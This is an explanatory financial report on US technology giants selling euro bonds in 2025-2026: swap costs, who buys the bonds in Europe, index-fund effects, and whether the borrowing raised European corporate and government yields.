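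Alphabet's planned investments in Europe are smaller than its euro debt. The ECB's *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026) links the company's 2025 euro bonds to commitments to invest €5.5bn in Germany by 2029 and €5bn in Belgium by 2027. That €10.5bn is most of the €13.25bn Alphabet borrowed in euros that year, but the company has now sold €28.25bn of euro bonds in total. Chips also make up a large part of a data centre's cost, and companies usually pay for them in dollars, even when the data centre is in Germany. Alphabet has further plans in France and the Nordic countries, but it probably relies on European revenue to match much of its euro debt.

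Even a company that wants euros should compare spreads first, because it can also sell dollar bonds and swap the money into euros. This costs about s($) + b over the euro swap rate. So, as before, selling euro bonds is cheaper if s(€) is less than s($) + b. On the table's figures, five-year euros would have cost Meta about 125 basis points over euro swaps if it had sold dollar bonds and swapped the money, and 103 if it had sold euro bonds.

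For 30-year money, selling dollar bonds and swapping the proceeds into euros looks cheaper by around half a percentage point. But Meta would have had to sell even more bonds in the US, where investors were already asking for higher yields, and find banks willing to commit to a 30-year swap. A company could reasonably pay extra to avoid both.

### Do the tech companies swap?

The best evidence suggests that the companies mostly keep the euros. Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, which helped arrange bond sales for both Alphabet and Amazon, told Reuters in June 2026 that the companies were mainly keeping the money in the currency they raised. He did not give a percentage, and he spoke before Meta's first euro sale.

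Alphabet's accounts support him. Alphabet says it uses foreign-currency debt to hedge its currency risk, along with forwards, options and cross-currency swaps. Euro debt can offset the risk on European income only if the company doesn't swap it into dollars, so Alphabet must be leaving at least some of it unswapped. The company names the Australian dollar, the pound, the Canadian dollar, the euro and the yen as its main currency exposures. By the end of August 2026 it had sold bonds in all five, and in only one other foreign currency, the Swiss franc.

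The companies' stated uses for the money don't settle the question. Alphabet earmarked its February sterling and franc bonds for general corporate purposes, according to Cleary Gottlieb, and did the same with its May euro bonds, which would allow it to spend the money anywhere. Amazon told Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss only that it regularly reviews its plans and bases its financing decisions on them, such as issuing bonds in several currencies.

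Swapping is common among large US companies. Liao searched the annual reports of S&P 500 companies and found that around 40% had issued foreign debt with a currency hedge in recent years. In May 2025 ING's analysts assumed that a US company selling euro bonds would normally swap to cover the exchange-rate risk for the life of the bond. Baratta's account suggests the tech companies are different, perhaps because they have so much business in Europe.

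When a US company borrows in euros and swaps the debt back into dollars, it pays exactly the difference between euro and dollar interest rates through the swap. Any saving therefore has to come from credit spreads or the cross-currency basis. Morningstar claims that this kind of borrowing can lower a company's overall cost, but wrongly attributes the saving to the difference in interest rates.

In the same article, however, comments by Swisscanto's Sven Wagner imply that Amazon's euro spreads were clearly above its dollar spreads. If so, borrowing in euros and swapping into dollars would have cost Amazon more than selling dollar bonds, unless the basis was strongly positive. But Wagner did not say which reference rates he was comparing. Dollar spreads are narrower when measured over Treasuries than over swaps, and for Meta's long bonds that choice changes the comparison by about 80 basis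 points.

ING makes a better argument for swapping than Morningstar does, because it starts from the spreads. ING's *US dollar credit supply* (2025), published in the week of Alphabet's second euro sale, reported a good saving for US tech companies because euro spreads were tight compared with dollar ones. In January 2026, ING's *Expect a record year for EUR corporate supply* (2026) still forecast a saving after swapping back to dollars, with the basis at very low levels. By June, dollar spreads had narrowed and the advantage had shrunk slightly, according to ING's *US dollar credit supply* (2026). The same report adds that the advantage depends heavily on the company. ING's market averages are therefore a weak guide to what Amazon or Alphabet would have saved.

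Between March and early August, spreads on Amazon's and Alphabet's euro bonds performed better than those on dollar bonds with similar sensitivity to interest rates, according to *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (Karoui, 2026), an analysis for the US bond manager PIMCO. The companies' finances are the same whichever currency they borrow in, so Karoui attributes the difference mainly to investors' fatigue with the supply of dollar bonds.

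These are changes in spreads, not levels, so they don't contradict Wagner. Amazon's euro bonds may have been the more expensive ones in March and become relatively cheaper by August. JPMorgan's John Servidea told Reuters in June that rates abroad were lower than in dollars in some cases and at least similar in others. He did not say whether he meant before or after a swap. If he meant after, Meta's five-year notes fit his description, but its long bonds don't.

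### Research on borrowing in two currencies

Liao found that companies often pay different spreads on their euro and dollar bonds, even though a company's risk of default doesn't depend on the currency of its bonds. In November 2014, for example, the US telephone company AT&T had a 15-year dollar bond with a spread of 203 basis points and a similar euro bond with a spread of 129.

Two bonds are rarely identical, so Liao compared thousands of them statistically. The data covered more than 35,000 corporate bonds from 2004 to 2016, and the comparison used only borrowers with bonds in more than one currency. For each month, Liao split the spread on every bond into parts:

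spread = currency effect + company effect + maturity effect + rating effect + remainder

Before the financial crisis, the choice between euros and dollars made almost no difference to the spread on comparable bonds. By 2016, spreads were about 70 basis points lower in euros.

Liao tested whether investors accepted lower euro spreads because of a link between defaults and exchange rates. If the euro tended to fall when a company defaulted, for instance, its euro bonds would be worth more than its dollar bonds, because holders would lose euros when euros were worth less. Prices of default insurance in different currencies implied almost no such link for 147 euro-area companies. A more likely explanation is that many investors mainly buy bonds in their own currency. Large purchases by the ECB can then lower euro spreads without lowering dollar spreads as much.

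Most of the apparent saving disappeared after currency hedging. When euro spreads were low, swapping euros into dollars was usually expensive, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Liao calls the combined difference the corporate basis:

corporate basis = s(€) − s($) − b

A positive figure means dollar bonds are cheaper. When the spread gap and the deviation from parity both exceeded 20 basis points, the corporate basis was only about a quarter as large.

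Companies' own borrowing helps to close the gap. When euro spreads are low, more US companies sell euro bonds and swap the money into dollars. The extra bonds push euro spreads up, and the extra demand for swaps pushes the basis down. Liao also found that individual large bond sales moved the cost of swapping. A company that borrowed €14.5bn, as Amazon did in March, and swapped all of it at once could therefore lose some of the saving.

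Liao's breakdown by type of borrower is less encouraging for the hyperscalers. US companies generally paid less by borrowing directly in dollars than by borrowing in euros and swapping into dollars, and so did companies rated AA- or better. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to both groups. But the data end in 2016, long before these companies had sold so many dollar bonds that investors began to tire of them.

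ECB economists Domenech Palacios, Jančoková and Tomov (2025) later applied the same method to US companies alone. In *Reverse Yankee bonds*, they used 6,212 dollar and euro bonds to compare borrowing costs with and without currency hedging. Without hedging, euros had usually been cheaper, and their advantage grew by about 50 basis points in 2024 as euro interest rates fell. With hedging, dollars were slightly cheaper on average, and the gap narrowed by only about 10 basis points in 2024.

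They also found that when borrowing in euros without a hedge became 10 basis points cheaper, the euro's share of US companies' bond sales rose by about half a percentage point, mostly within two months. The response to hedged costs was similar in size, but hedged costs moved much less. In separate regressions on data since 2017, unhedged costs explained up to 40% of the changes in the euro's share over six months, and hedged costs explained less than 20%. Differences in interest rates alone explained up to 30%, and the basis explained only 4%.

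If every US company swapped its euros into dollars, the difference between euro and dollar interest rates should have little effect on euro bond sales. The two are strongly linked, which suggests that many companies keep the money in euros or leave part of the currency risk unhedged. The link could also partly reflect other changes at the same time, although the economists controlled for takeovers of European companies and for market volatility.

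Domenech Palacios and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2024, so they don't include the hyperscalers' recent euro bonds. The ECB's June 2026 review is more up to date but doesn't repeat the calculation. It reports that international bond sales in euros grew by almost 50% in 2025, with US borrowers responsible for nearly a quarter, and cites favourable costs as one reason. It also notes that US companies "sometimes" swap the money back into dollars.

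The hyperscalers sold nearly three times as many euro bonds in 2026 as in 2025, mainly because they borrowed nearly three times as much overall. Euro bonds made up about 14% of their bond sales in 2025 and about 15% between January and early November 2026, so the increase can be explained without lower borrowing costs in euros.

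## Who buys the bonds in Europe?

The main European buyers are insurers, pension funds and bond funds. Insurers and pension funds need long, safe bonds to match payments they will owe decades from now. Some fund managers want more technology bonds in portfolios full of banks and utilities. Funds that track an index have to buy nearly every bond added to it.

According to the ECB, hyperscalers' bonds made up 15% of the increase in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026. Duquerroy and colleagues report strong demand from pension funds and insurers. In August the same companies still accounted for only slightly over 1% of benchmark indices. That share is much smaller because it covers all the bonds in the market rather than one year's growth in holdings.

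The 15% doesn't mean that euro area investors were unusually keen. Alphabet and Amazon sold €27.75bn of euro bonds in those 12 months and had almost nothing to repay. ING put companies' net issuance at around €180bn a year, so the two companies supplied about 15% of the additional bonds:

27.75/180 ≈ 15.4%

Euro area investors therefore seem to have bought hyperscalers' bonds roughly in proportion to the supply. The comparison is approximate because ING and the ECB may count different bonds, and their figures cover slightly different periods.

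Banks probably hold only a small share of the bonds. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) indicates that euro area banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, and that some other financial firms are more vulnerable.

### Why insurers and pension funds want long bonds

Suppose an insurer has promised to pay €100m in 30 years. If it can earn 4% a year, it needs about €30.8m today:

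100/1.04³⁰ ≈ 30.8

If interest rates then fall to 3%, it needs €41.2m to keep the same promise. Whether it has that much depends on what it bought with the €30.8m.

| Investment | Value after rates fall to 3% | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year bond with a 4% coupon | €32.2m | €9.0m |
| 30-year bond with a 4% coupon | €36.9m | €4.3m |
| 30-year bond with a single payment at maturity | €41.2m | none |

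All three investments gain value when rates fall, but the five-year bond gains far too little. The ordinary 30-year bond does better, but its coupons arrive early and the insurer has to reinvest them at the lower rate. This mismatch between investments and promises is called a duration gap. According to the ECB, insurers and pension funds usually hedge it with long bonds and with swaps, mostly with banks, in which they receive a fixed rate.

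Buyers also want safe bonds, because a company's ability to repay can change a lot over 30 years. European rules strengthen this preference by requiring insurers to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds.

European companies sell few bonds that are both long and highly rated. Duquerroy and colleagues found that most of these companies are rated between A and BBB, and that they borrow for very long periods less often than the hyperscalers do. One likely reason is that they have traditionally relied on banks, which rarely lend for 30 years. A BBB-rated company would also have to pay a high interest rate to borrow for that long. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are all rated AA- or better, and Meta's sale and two of Alphabet's included bonds of more than 35 years.

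The usual alternative for most long-term investors is government debt. Euro area investors other than banks hold over half of long-dated euro government bonds, by the ECB's count. Hyperscalers pay more than governments. Alphabet's 19-year bonds yielded 5.29% in November, 1.7 percentage points above German government bonds of the same maturity, according to 昭东 and colleagues. An insurer that chose €100m of Alphabet's bonds over Germany's would earn an extra €1.7m a year for taking the risk that Alphabet doesn't repay.

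Insurers' demand for bonds has limits. FXStreet's *Euro rates may need to rise more to attract demand in 2026* (2026), an analysis by ING, estimates that insurers would buy a net €40bn of government bonds in 2026, after €49bn in 2025. The 2026 estimate is close to the €38.5bn of euro bonds sold by the hyperscalers that year. ING also describes insurers as sensitive to price, and they seem to buy more when 30-year yields are well above five-year yields.

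Pension funds may be less dependable buyers. ING expected them to sell more government bonds than they bought in 2026, because Dutch funds are moving from promised pensions to ones that depend more on investment returns. This reduces their need to match payments far in the future. They might still buy Amazon's bonds for the higher yield while selling government bonds, which would fit the strong demand the ECB found. But the ECB's holdings data end in March, before most of the 2026 sales.

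### How a bond gets into an index

Investors use bond indices as a standard to measure funds against. An index provider such as Bloomberg or ICE lists the bonds that meet its rules and calculates their combined return. Most corporate bond indices weight each bond by the market value of the amount outstanding, so the companies that owe the most have the largest weights.

A new bond usually reaches a tracking fund in four steps:

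1. The company sells the bond, and trading begins.
2. The index provider checks it against the rules. A typical euro corporate index requires an investment-grade rating, a minimum size and at least a year left to maturity.
3. At the next rebalancing, normally at the end of the month, the provider adds the bond and recalculates every weight.
4. The fund compares its portfolio with the new weights and buys what it is missing.

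An index fund's managers buy the bond without judging whether it is good value, because they have promised clients the return of the index. If they leave out a large bond that then does well, the fund returns less than the index.

In this example, a small index has four borrowers and €100bn of bonds, and a technology company adds €25bn. The last two columns show a fund with €1bn invested in the index.

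| Borrower | Bonds outstanding | Old weight | New weight | Fund's holding before | Fund's holding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | €40bn | 40% | 32% | €400m | €320m |
| Utility | €30bn | 30% | 24% | €300m | €240m |
| Carmaker | €20bn | 20% | 16% | €200m | €160m |
| Telephone company | €10bn | 10% | 8% | €100m | €80m |
| Technology company | €25bn | none | 20% | none | €200m |

The other four borrowers have not repaid anything, and their finances are the same as before. Their weights still fall by a fifth, because each now makes up part of a larger total:

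new weight = old weight × 100/(100 + 25)

If the fund gets no new money, it has to sell €200m of the other companies' bonds to pay for the technology company's. With €250m of new money from clients, it could buy its full share and keep everything it already owns.

In practice, one sale has a far smaller effect. If €40bn of hyperscaler bonds made up slightly over 1% of the euro indices, those indices contained a bit less than €4tn of bonds. Amazon's €14.5bn sale in March would have made up about 0.4% of them. A €10bn tracking fund would have needed about €40m of Amazon's bonds, and another company's weight would have fallen from 1% to about 0.996%.

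Funds also have ways to avoid selling. Bonds leave the index every month as they come close to maturity, and a fund can spend the money from those bonds on the new ones. Many tracking funds hold only a sample of the bonds in their index, so they might buy three or four of Amazon's eight tranches and still follow the index closely.

### How much technology do the indices contain?

Technology's weight in euro bond indices is about a third of its weight in comparable US ones, according to Duquerroy and colleagues. The sector's share of Morningstar's euro corporate index rose quickly, from 3.97% at the end of 2025 to 4.82% by the middle of 2026. That 0.85-point increase exceeded the 0.54-point rise in the share of all US companies. Hyperscalers accounted for most of technology's growth, so the share of US companies in other sectors probably fell.

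Hyperscalers' share of European bond indices could grow as it has in the US. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors*, a summary of a Reuters column by Altaf Kassam, cites calculations by the investment consultancy bfinance. The five hyperscalers made up 4.85% of Bloomberg's US corporate index in late 2026, up from 2.67% at the end of 2024. Their share of the index's interest-rate risk was higher, at 6.3%, because their bonds have longer maturities than average. Their share of the risk is probably higher than their index share in Europe too, because they also borrow for longer than other companies there.

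Some counts of AI debt are much higher because they include more companies. *Tech issues*, by the British fund manager M&G, uses a JPMorgan index to put AI at 14% of the US high-grade market. On that measure, AI had overtaken US banks as the largest sector.

After Alphabet and Meta sold €15bn of bonds in November, the hyperscalers' share of the euro indices was probably around 1.5%. To match their 4.85% share of the US indices, they would have to sell roughly another €130bn of euro bonds, even if no other issuer's debt grew.

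### Why some fund managers buy and others refuse

Managers who choose their own bonds often mention the lack of technology companies in Europe. Nicolas Forest, chief investment officer of the European asset manager Candriam, told Reuters in June that he was buying hyperscalers' euro bonds to gain exposure to the sector. Banks, utilities and traditional industrial companies make up much of the euro market, so adding a large technology company makes a bond portfolio more varied. It may diversify a client's savings as a whole less, because a client who also owns a world share fund already has a lot of money in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

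Carlo De Luca, head of asset management at Gamma Capital Markets, told Morningstar that the bonds also appeal to investors because they are safe by the standards of corporate debt and offer a choice of maturities, some of 30 years or more. They are also issued in large amounts, he said, which makes them easier to trade. M&G points to the companies' strong finances and low debt. It adds that some investors have asked whether the safest technology companies are better risks than the US government.

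The bonds also give investors a way to reduce their dollar holdings, which Reuters reported they had been seeking because of geopolitical tension and uncertainty about US policy. A euro bond from Amazon lets a European fund lend to an American company without owning dollars or paying to hedge them.

Other managers have stayed away, including David Roberts and Alex Ralph of Nedgroup Investments. In *Why bonds are not the way to play the AI theme* (2026), they warned against relying on a speculative growth story for extra income. Bonds are an awkward way to bet on AI because if it succeeds, shareholders can make many times their money while bondholders get the same coupon, and if it fails badly, both can lose. But Roberts and Ralph were warning about AI debt in general, which includes much weaker borrowers than Alphabet.

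In *Should bond investors avoid the hyperscalers?*, Stephen Snowden (2026), head of fixed income at the British fund company Artemis, describes a client who took the opposite view, that Alphabet and Microsoft were excellent borrowers whose bonds yielded more than their risk warranted. Snowden preferred a software provider and a data centre company. Neither he nor the Nedgroup managers were discussing euro bonds in particular.

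Aberdeen Investments, another British manager, takes a middle position in *AI fever hits bond markets*. It sees the heavy supply as a chance for its short-dated funds to buy good companies' bonds at better yields. In funds that hold longer-dated bonds, it limits its exposure and keeps room for the next round of bond sales.

Aberdeen is cautious about long bonds, whereas insurers want them, and both positions make sense. When yields rise, a 30-year bond loses value, but the present value of what an insurer owes in 30 years also falls. A bond fund has no such liability to offset the loss, and its clients may check the price every day and withdraw their money.

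### Are European savings paying for American AI?

When European insurers and pension funds buy Amazon's bonds, they are investing other people's money, so European savers are to some extent lending to Amazon indirectly. De Luca found it striking that European pension and insurance savings were helping to finance US cloud and AI infrastructure while Europe struggled to produce technology leaders of its own.

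*Comment votre assurance-vie et votre épargne financent sans le savoir l'IA* (Guyot, 2026), published on the technology site Clubic, argues that French savers are unknowingly financing Google's and Amazon's AI through life insurance and other savings. Many French households use life insurance as a savings account. Insurers put much of that money into bonds, and few policyholders are likely to check which ones.

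The amounts are still small for most people. Someone with €10,000 in a fund that tracks the euro corporate index had a little over €100 in hyperscaler bonds in August 2026 and perhaps €150 after the November sales. Euro area households also keep a relatively large share of their financial assets in bank deposits, according to the ECB, and deposits don't give them direct ownership of these bonds.

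European savings were also flowing to the US long before Alphabet's first euro bond, mainly through shares. According to an ECB blog post republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business association, the euro area's investment funds, insurers and similar firms moved their portfolios towards foreign assets, especially US shares. The post argues that this left less finance for companies at home. The hyperscalers' euro bonds extend that shift to the euro corporate bond market, where European investors used to lend mostly to European companies.

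Alphabet's May bonds and Meta's November bonds pay a combined €830m in interest a year, an average of 4.6% on €18bn. Insurers and fund companies keep part of the interest as fees and profit and pass the rest on to savers. The extra yield over government bonds compensates for risk, and bondholders don't share in the profits if AI turns out to be as valuable as the companies hope.

Some of the money also stays in Europe. Alphabet's planned investments in Germany and Belgium equal 37% of what it has borrowed in euros. A European data centre brings construction work, local taxes and nearby computing capacity, but much of its cost goes on chips from American companies, and the profits belong to its American owner.

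It is hard to say how much European investment the bonds pay for. The companies mostly keep the euros they raise, Baratta told Reuters, but borrowing in euros can free their other money for use elsewhere. Suppose Alphabet earns €3bn in Europe and spends €3bn there on wages, power and buildings. If it borrows another €3bn to pay those bills, it can send its European earnings to the US to build data centres. The borrowed euros are then spent in Europe without increasing investment there.

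De Luca's contrast with Europe's lack of technology leaders also depends on where savers' money would otherwise have gone. An insurer that wanted a 30-year bond with an AA rating would probably have bought government debt or another large company's bond instead. Young technology companies rarely sell such bonds. They need investors who will buy shares and accept that many of the companies will fail, so keeping the hyperscalers out of the euro bond market would do little by itself to help Europe produce a company like Google.

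## Has the borrowing raised costs for European companies and governments?

Up to August 2026 the hyperscalers' euro bonds had little measurable effect on what other European companies paid to borrow. Spreads then widened in October, and the prospect of many more technology bonds was probably one reason. Government yields rose much further, mainly because of inflation, higher ECB interest rates and worries about public debt. The hyperscalers may also have contributed to that rise, but more through their borrowing in dollars than in euros.

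### How tech bonds could raise other borrowers' costs

In their August article for the ECB's blog, Duquerroy and colleagues describe three channels through which the hyperscalers could crowd out other borrowers.

One way the borrowing can raise costs for others is by adding to the supply of new bonds. Amazon can't sell €14.5bn of bonds at once without offering an attractive spread, and investors can then ask similar companies for more too. If a new Amazon bond pays 100 basis points over mid-swaps, few investors will accept 70 on a European company's bond with the same rating and maturity. Costs should therefore rise most for borrowers that, like the hyperscalers, issue long, highly rated bonds. They can rise even before a sale if investors hold off buying in the hope of wider spreads.

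The borrowing could also raise costs because investors have limited room on their balance sheets. An insurer with no spare cash might sell a utility's bond to buy Alphabet's, which raises the utility's borrowing costs. If this is happening, other companies should receive fewer orders for their new bonds. Governments' costs could rise too, because pension funds and insurers may treat a long hyperscaler bond as a substitute for very safe debt.

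The last channel is bond indices, because funds that track an index have to buy the hyperscalers' new bonds and may sell a little of everything else in it. This should affect other companies in the index, whatever their industry, mostly around the monthly rebalancing. Funds that track a corporate index have no government bonds to sell, so the shift out of government debt that Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe* suggests would come only from funds that track a broader index with both kinds of debt. The hyperscalers' weight in such an index is even smaller.

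### Is there a fixed pool of money?

How much Big Tech's borrowing crowds out other borrowers, if at all, depends on whether investors can find more money to lend. Duquerroy and colleagues compare investors' money to a pie. If its size is fixed, a larger slice for Amazon leaves less for other borrowers.

Suppose European companies plan to sell €100bn of bonds, and investors have exactly €100bn for them. A technology company then offers another €15bn. Yields have to rise until investors find more money or European companies drop some of their plans. If each extra basis point attracts €3bn from investors and leads European companies to cancel €1bn of sales, then

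rise in yields = 15/(3 + 1) = 3.75 basis points

In this invented example, investors lend €11.25bn more and European companies borrow €3.75bn less. If investors had no more money to lend at any price, yields would have to rise by 15 basis points, and European companies would cut their borrowing by the full €15bn. Other borrowers' costs can therefore rise even when investors lend more in total.

In practice, the pool of money available for bonds does seem to grow. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote in a letter to two members of the European Parliament that euro area investors had absorbed the hyperscalers' bonds smoothly while also increasing their holdings of government bonds. If the pool were fixed, they would have had to cut back on something else. She also cites a European Commission estimate that European households save around €1.4tn a year. The hyperscalers' €38.5bn of euro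 bonds in 2026 are less than 3% of that, although households keep much of their savings in bank deposits, and it may take higher yields to draw that money into bonds.

The ECB is also leaving other investors with more debt of every kind to absorb, because it is reducing the large bond holdings it built up when inflation was very low. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, said in December that this was still affecting long-term yields, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Lane links rise in long-term euro yields to global forces*.

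### European companies up to August

The ECB's economists found little sign of crowding out up to August, although hyperscalers accounted for almost 10% of new euro bonds from non-financial companies by then. Other companies' spreads had stayed stable while the hyperscalers' rose. Cover ratios for euro area companies, which compare investors' orders with the amount of bonds on offer, were strong and had changed little. They should have fallen if investors had turned other companies away to make room for the hyperscalers' bonds.

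Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on days when a hyperscaler was selling. A delay of a few days costs little, though borrowing costs can rise while a company waits. Avoiding the hyperscalers was also fairly easy, because they made only two euro bond sales in the first eight months of 2026.

These delays make the rest of the evidence slightly too reassuring. A company that puts off a sale on a bad day doesn't appear in that day's figures, so the cover ratios come mainly from sales with less competition. The averages could also hide an effect on the few European companies that sell long, highly rated bonds, where the extra supply should matter most. Stable spreads don't rule out crowding out either, because spreads might have narrowed without the hyperscalers' borrowing.

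European companies were more worried about the autumn. GlobalCapital's August podcast *All eyes on the hyperscalers* describes established borrowers who feared that wider spreads on hyperscalers' bonds would raise their own borrowing costs. These borrowers' bonds were expensive at the time, so investors had plenty of room to ask for wider spreads.

In September, however, investors in highly rated corporate bonds were cautious about AI-related debt but still bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial companies, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). This is the reverse of crowding out. A fund that already owns a lot of technology debt may want bonds from a railway or a food company to balance it, and might even accept a lower yield to get them.

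The ECB has since returned to the subject in its Economic Bulletin, where *Artificial intelligence and European firms* (Steffensen, 2026) discusses the cost of market-based financing.

### What changed in October?

Spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds in Europe widened by 11 basis points in October, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets as bond issuance accelerates*, a summary of a Reuters report. For a company selling €500m of bonds, that adds €550,000 a year in interest. If the same increase applied to all of the roughly €485bn of bonds that ING expected companies to sell in Europe in 2026, it would add about €530m a year.

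Hyperscalers' own bonds can't account for the change, because they made up only slightly over 1% of the euro indices. Even if their spreads had widened by 60 basis points in that one month, the average would have risen by less than one:

1% × 60 = 0.6 basis points

Other companies' spreads must therefore have widened by around 10 basis points, a clear change from the stability the ECB found in the summer.

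New supply can't explain it directly either, because no hyperscaler sold euro bonds in October. Expected supply is a more plausible explanation. In the third week of the month, Meta disclosed that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and wanted to do so before competitors used up the available sources of finance. 华尔街见闻's *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that on Thursday of that week global investment-grade spreads reached their widest level since May 2025.

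The same article also cites rising oil prices and political turmoil in France as causes. In it, Lakshmanan R of CreditSights said he saw the start of a more lasting change in the price of credit risk, caused by several global problems at once. The volatility affected borrowers outside the AI business, such as the Export-Import Bank of Korea, which postponed a sale of yen bonds.

Hedgeweek attributes the widening in spreads partly to doubts about whether AI investment will be profitable. If the investment disappoints, Europe's chip-equipment makers and power companies could lose orders, and investors would want a higher spread for that risk even if they had cash to spare. Competition for investors' money also widens spreads, and a single average for all companies can't separate the two effects.

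Some European companies are responding by borrowing for five to seven years instead of the traditional ten, which Hedgeweek describes as a way to manage funding costs. This also moves them away from the long maturities where the hyperscalers are most active, so it could be a mild form of crowding out.

But borrowing for longer had become expensive for everyone. In mid-October the European Union paid 3.775% on a seven-year bond and 4.353% on a 15-year one, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises €10 billion in bonds as demand surges to historic highs* (2026). A borrower on those terms could sell the seven-year bond and replace it in 2033. It would save money as long as it paid less than about 4.9% for the remaining eight years:

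(1.04353¹⁵/1.03775⁷)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 4.9%

A finance director who expects rates to be lower than that by 2033 would choose the shorter bond even if Alphabet were not in the market. The risk is that by then rates will be higher or investors less willing to lend.

Higher interest costs are already reducing European companies' profits, but the hyperscalers can't be responsible for most of that. Goldman Sachs calculated that interest costs have risen by half as a share of sales since 2022 for companies in the Stoxx 600, an index of large European shares. That lowered their profits by more than 5%, according to 第一财经's *从美国到欧洲，AI融资热下暗藏“债券过剩”风险？* (2026). In 2022, about three years before Alphabet's first euro bond, the ECB was raising interest rates to fight inflation. Companies replace their older, low-interest debt gradually, so their interest costs would have kept rising for years even without the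 hyperscalers' borrowing.

### What did Lagarde say about government yields?

Lagarde's letter of 6 November is the ECB's most direct statement on whether the hyperscalers have raised governments' borrowing costs. She wrote that there was no evidence so far of a significant spillover from their euro bonds to the rates that EU governments pay. For companies, she reported only "small and temporary" effects on the timing and pricing of similar bonds.

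Three days earlier, Hedgeweek had reported that Lagarde had said tech borrowing was contributing to rising government bond yields. Its article doesn't specify which governments she meant or where she said it. Reuters coverage of a meeting in Bangkok on 17 October shows how easily a reporter's explanation can be mistaken for hers. *ECB’s Lagarde says bond selloff will slow inflation* (Canepa, 2026) lists competition for credit from AI investment among the reasons for higher yields, just before reporting her comments. That explanation is the reporter's, and the passages quoted from Lagarde's speech don't mention AI.

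Lagarde was clearer in an interview with the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. According to the Italian news agency Radiocor's *Bce: Lagarde, rendimenti bond elevati per concorrenza su finanziamento*, she said that long-term yields had risen all over the world because of inflation from geopolitical tensions, more government borrowing worldwide, and competition for finance between governments and hyperscalers. Radiocor's summary appeared on 7 November, so the interview is unlikely to be the source of the remark in Hedgeweek. But the two probably express the same view, in which case she meant long-term government yields in general, not the effect of euro bonds on European governments.

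The interview and the letter are compatible because the letter covers only the hyperscalers' euro bonds, while the interview covers all their borrowing, most of which is in dollars. In *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, also sees the effect of the companies' borrowing in US Treasury yields. Duquerroy and colleagues mention reports that AI borrowing had helped to raise inflation-adjusted long-term US yields, but they saw no such effect in the euro area.

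Higher US yields can still raise European yields, and Lagarde's letter doesn't rule this out. When US Treasuries yield more, investors have less reason to hold German or French bonds at the old price, and will sell some of them until their yields rise too. AI spending could therefore raise European governments' borrowing costs even if no hyperscaler had ever sold a euro bond.

The letter also adds little evidence to the ECB's August article, which it cites as its source. That article's data end before the autumn sell-off. The article charts corporate spreads but gives no estimate for government yields, stating only that no spillovers were evident. Lagarde usefully adds that investors' holdings of government bonds are growing, but those holdings can grow while yields rise. For example, investors might be buying more because the bonds have become cheaper.

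Demand for European Union bonds in October supports her view that investors still had money. The seven- and 15-year bonds raised €5bn each, and orders reached 14.6 and 17.4 times the amount on offer, respectively. The 15-year bond is the kind of long, safe debt that hyperscalers' bonds could replace in an insurer's portfolio. But a large order book, as with Meta's record sale, shows only that investors found the yield attractive. The EU might have received fewer orders but paid less if the hyperscalers had not been in the market.

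Research published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compares local governments' borrowing costs with the spread of AI in each area, but it doesn't measure what happens when technology companies compete with cities for investors' money. According to 第一财经, the research found that borrowing costs for cities and regions in Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Canada tended to rise where the use of AI was spreading fastest, while in the US, AI investment went together with lower local borrowing costs. The study came out in January 2026, before Amazon or Meta had sold any of their new euro bonds.

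### Why did French yields rise?

French ten-year government yields rose from about 3.7% to nearly 5% in the six months to early November, 第一财经 reports. The rise coincided with the AI borrowing boom, but several other factors were pushing yields up at the same time.

| Possible cause | Where yields should rise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and ECB rate rises | All euro area governments | The ECB raised rates twice in the four months to mid-October |
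| Higher premium for long-term lending | Long bonds worldwide | Long-term yields rose in most large economies |
| French debt and politics | France much more than Germany | French debt reached 119% of GDP, with a deficit above 5% |
| Hyperscalers' euro bonds | Safe, long euro bonds, around each sale | No sales between May and November |
| Hyperscalers' dollar bonds | The US first, then Europe | About $75bn of sales from July to October |

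Inflation had raised yields well before the autumn. On 31 August German ten-year yields reached 3.32%, their highest since 2011, after an escalation in the war with Iran. Euractiv attributes the rise to fears of higher inflation and expectations that the ECB would raise rates. Canepa reported in October that the ECB was likely to raise its policy rate again in December, to 2.75%. Investors won't lend to France for ten years at 3.7% if they expect to earn nearly 3% on short-term deposits and worry that inflation will stay high.

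Lane's December speech helps to separate this general rise from the part that is particular to France. He used the ten-year euro overnight index swap rate, which reflects expected short-term interest rates plus a premium for tying up money at a fixed rate. It contains no French credit risk. At the end of November it was about 0.65 percentage points above its 2024 average. Even if the whole increase had come in the same six months, it would explain only half of the rise in French yields:

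1.3 − 0.65 = 0.65 points

At least half of the increase would then come from something that affects France more than other countries. The calculation is rough and would not hold if the swap rate in the spring had been below its 2024 average. But Lane also said that largely global forces had exposed weaknesses in individual countries' debt and widened the gaps between their yields.

A comparison with Germany supports the same conclusion. Germany's 19-year bonds yielded about 3.6% in early November, 1.7 points less than Alphabet's. Ten-year German bonds normally yield less than 19-year ones, so France was paying at least around 1.4 points more than Germany. If the hyperscalers' bonds were replacing safe government debt in investors' portfolios, German yields should have risen at least as much as French ones.

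France is a reason to be careful with this argument. Alphabet's 2039 notes yielded about as much as ten-year French bonds in early November, so an investor nervous about France could instead lend to an AA+ rated company for a similar return, though for a few years longer. The hyperscalers may therefore compete more directly with France than with Germany, even though their bonds are safer than most corporate debt. Lagarde told Yomiuri Shimbun that heavily indebted countries were more sensitive to rising global rates. A small rise in rates caused by AI borrowing could therefore affect France more.

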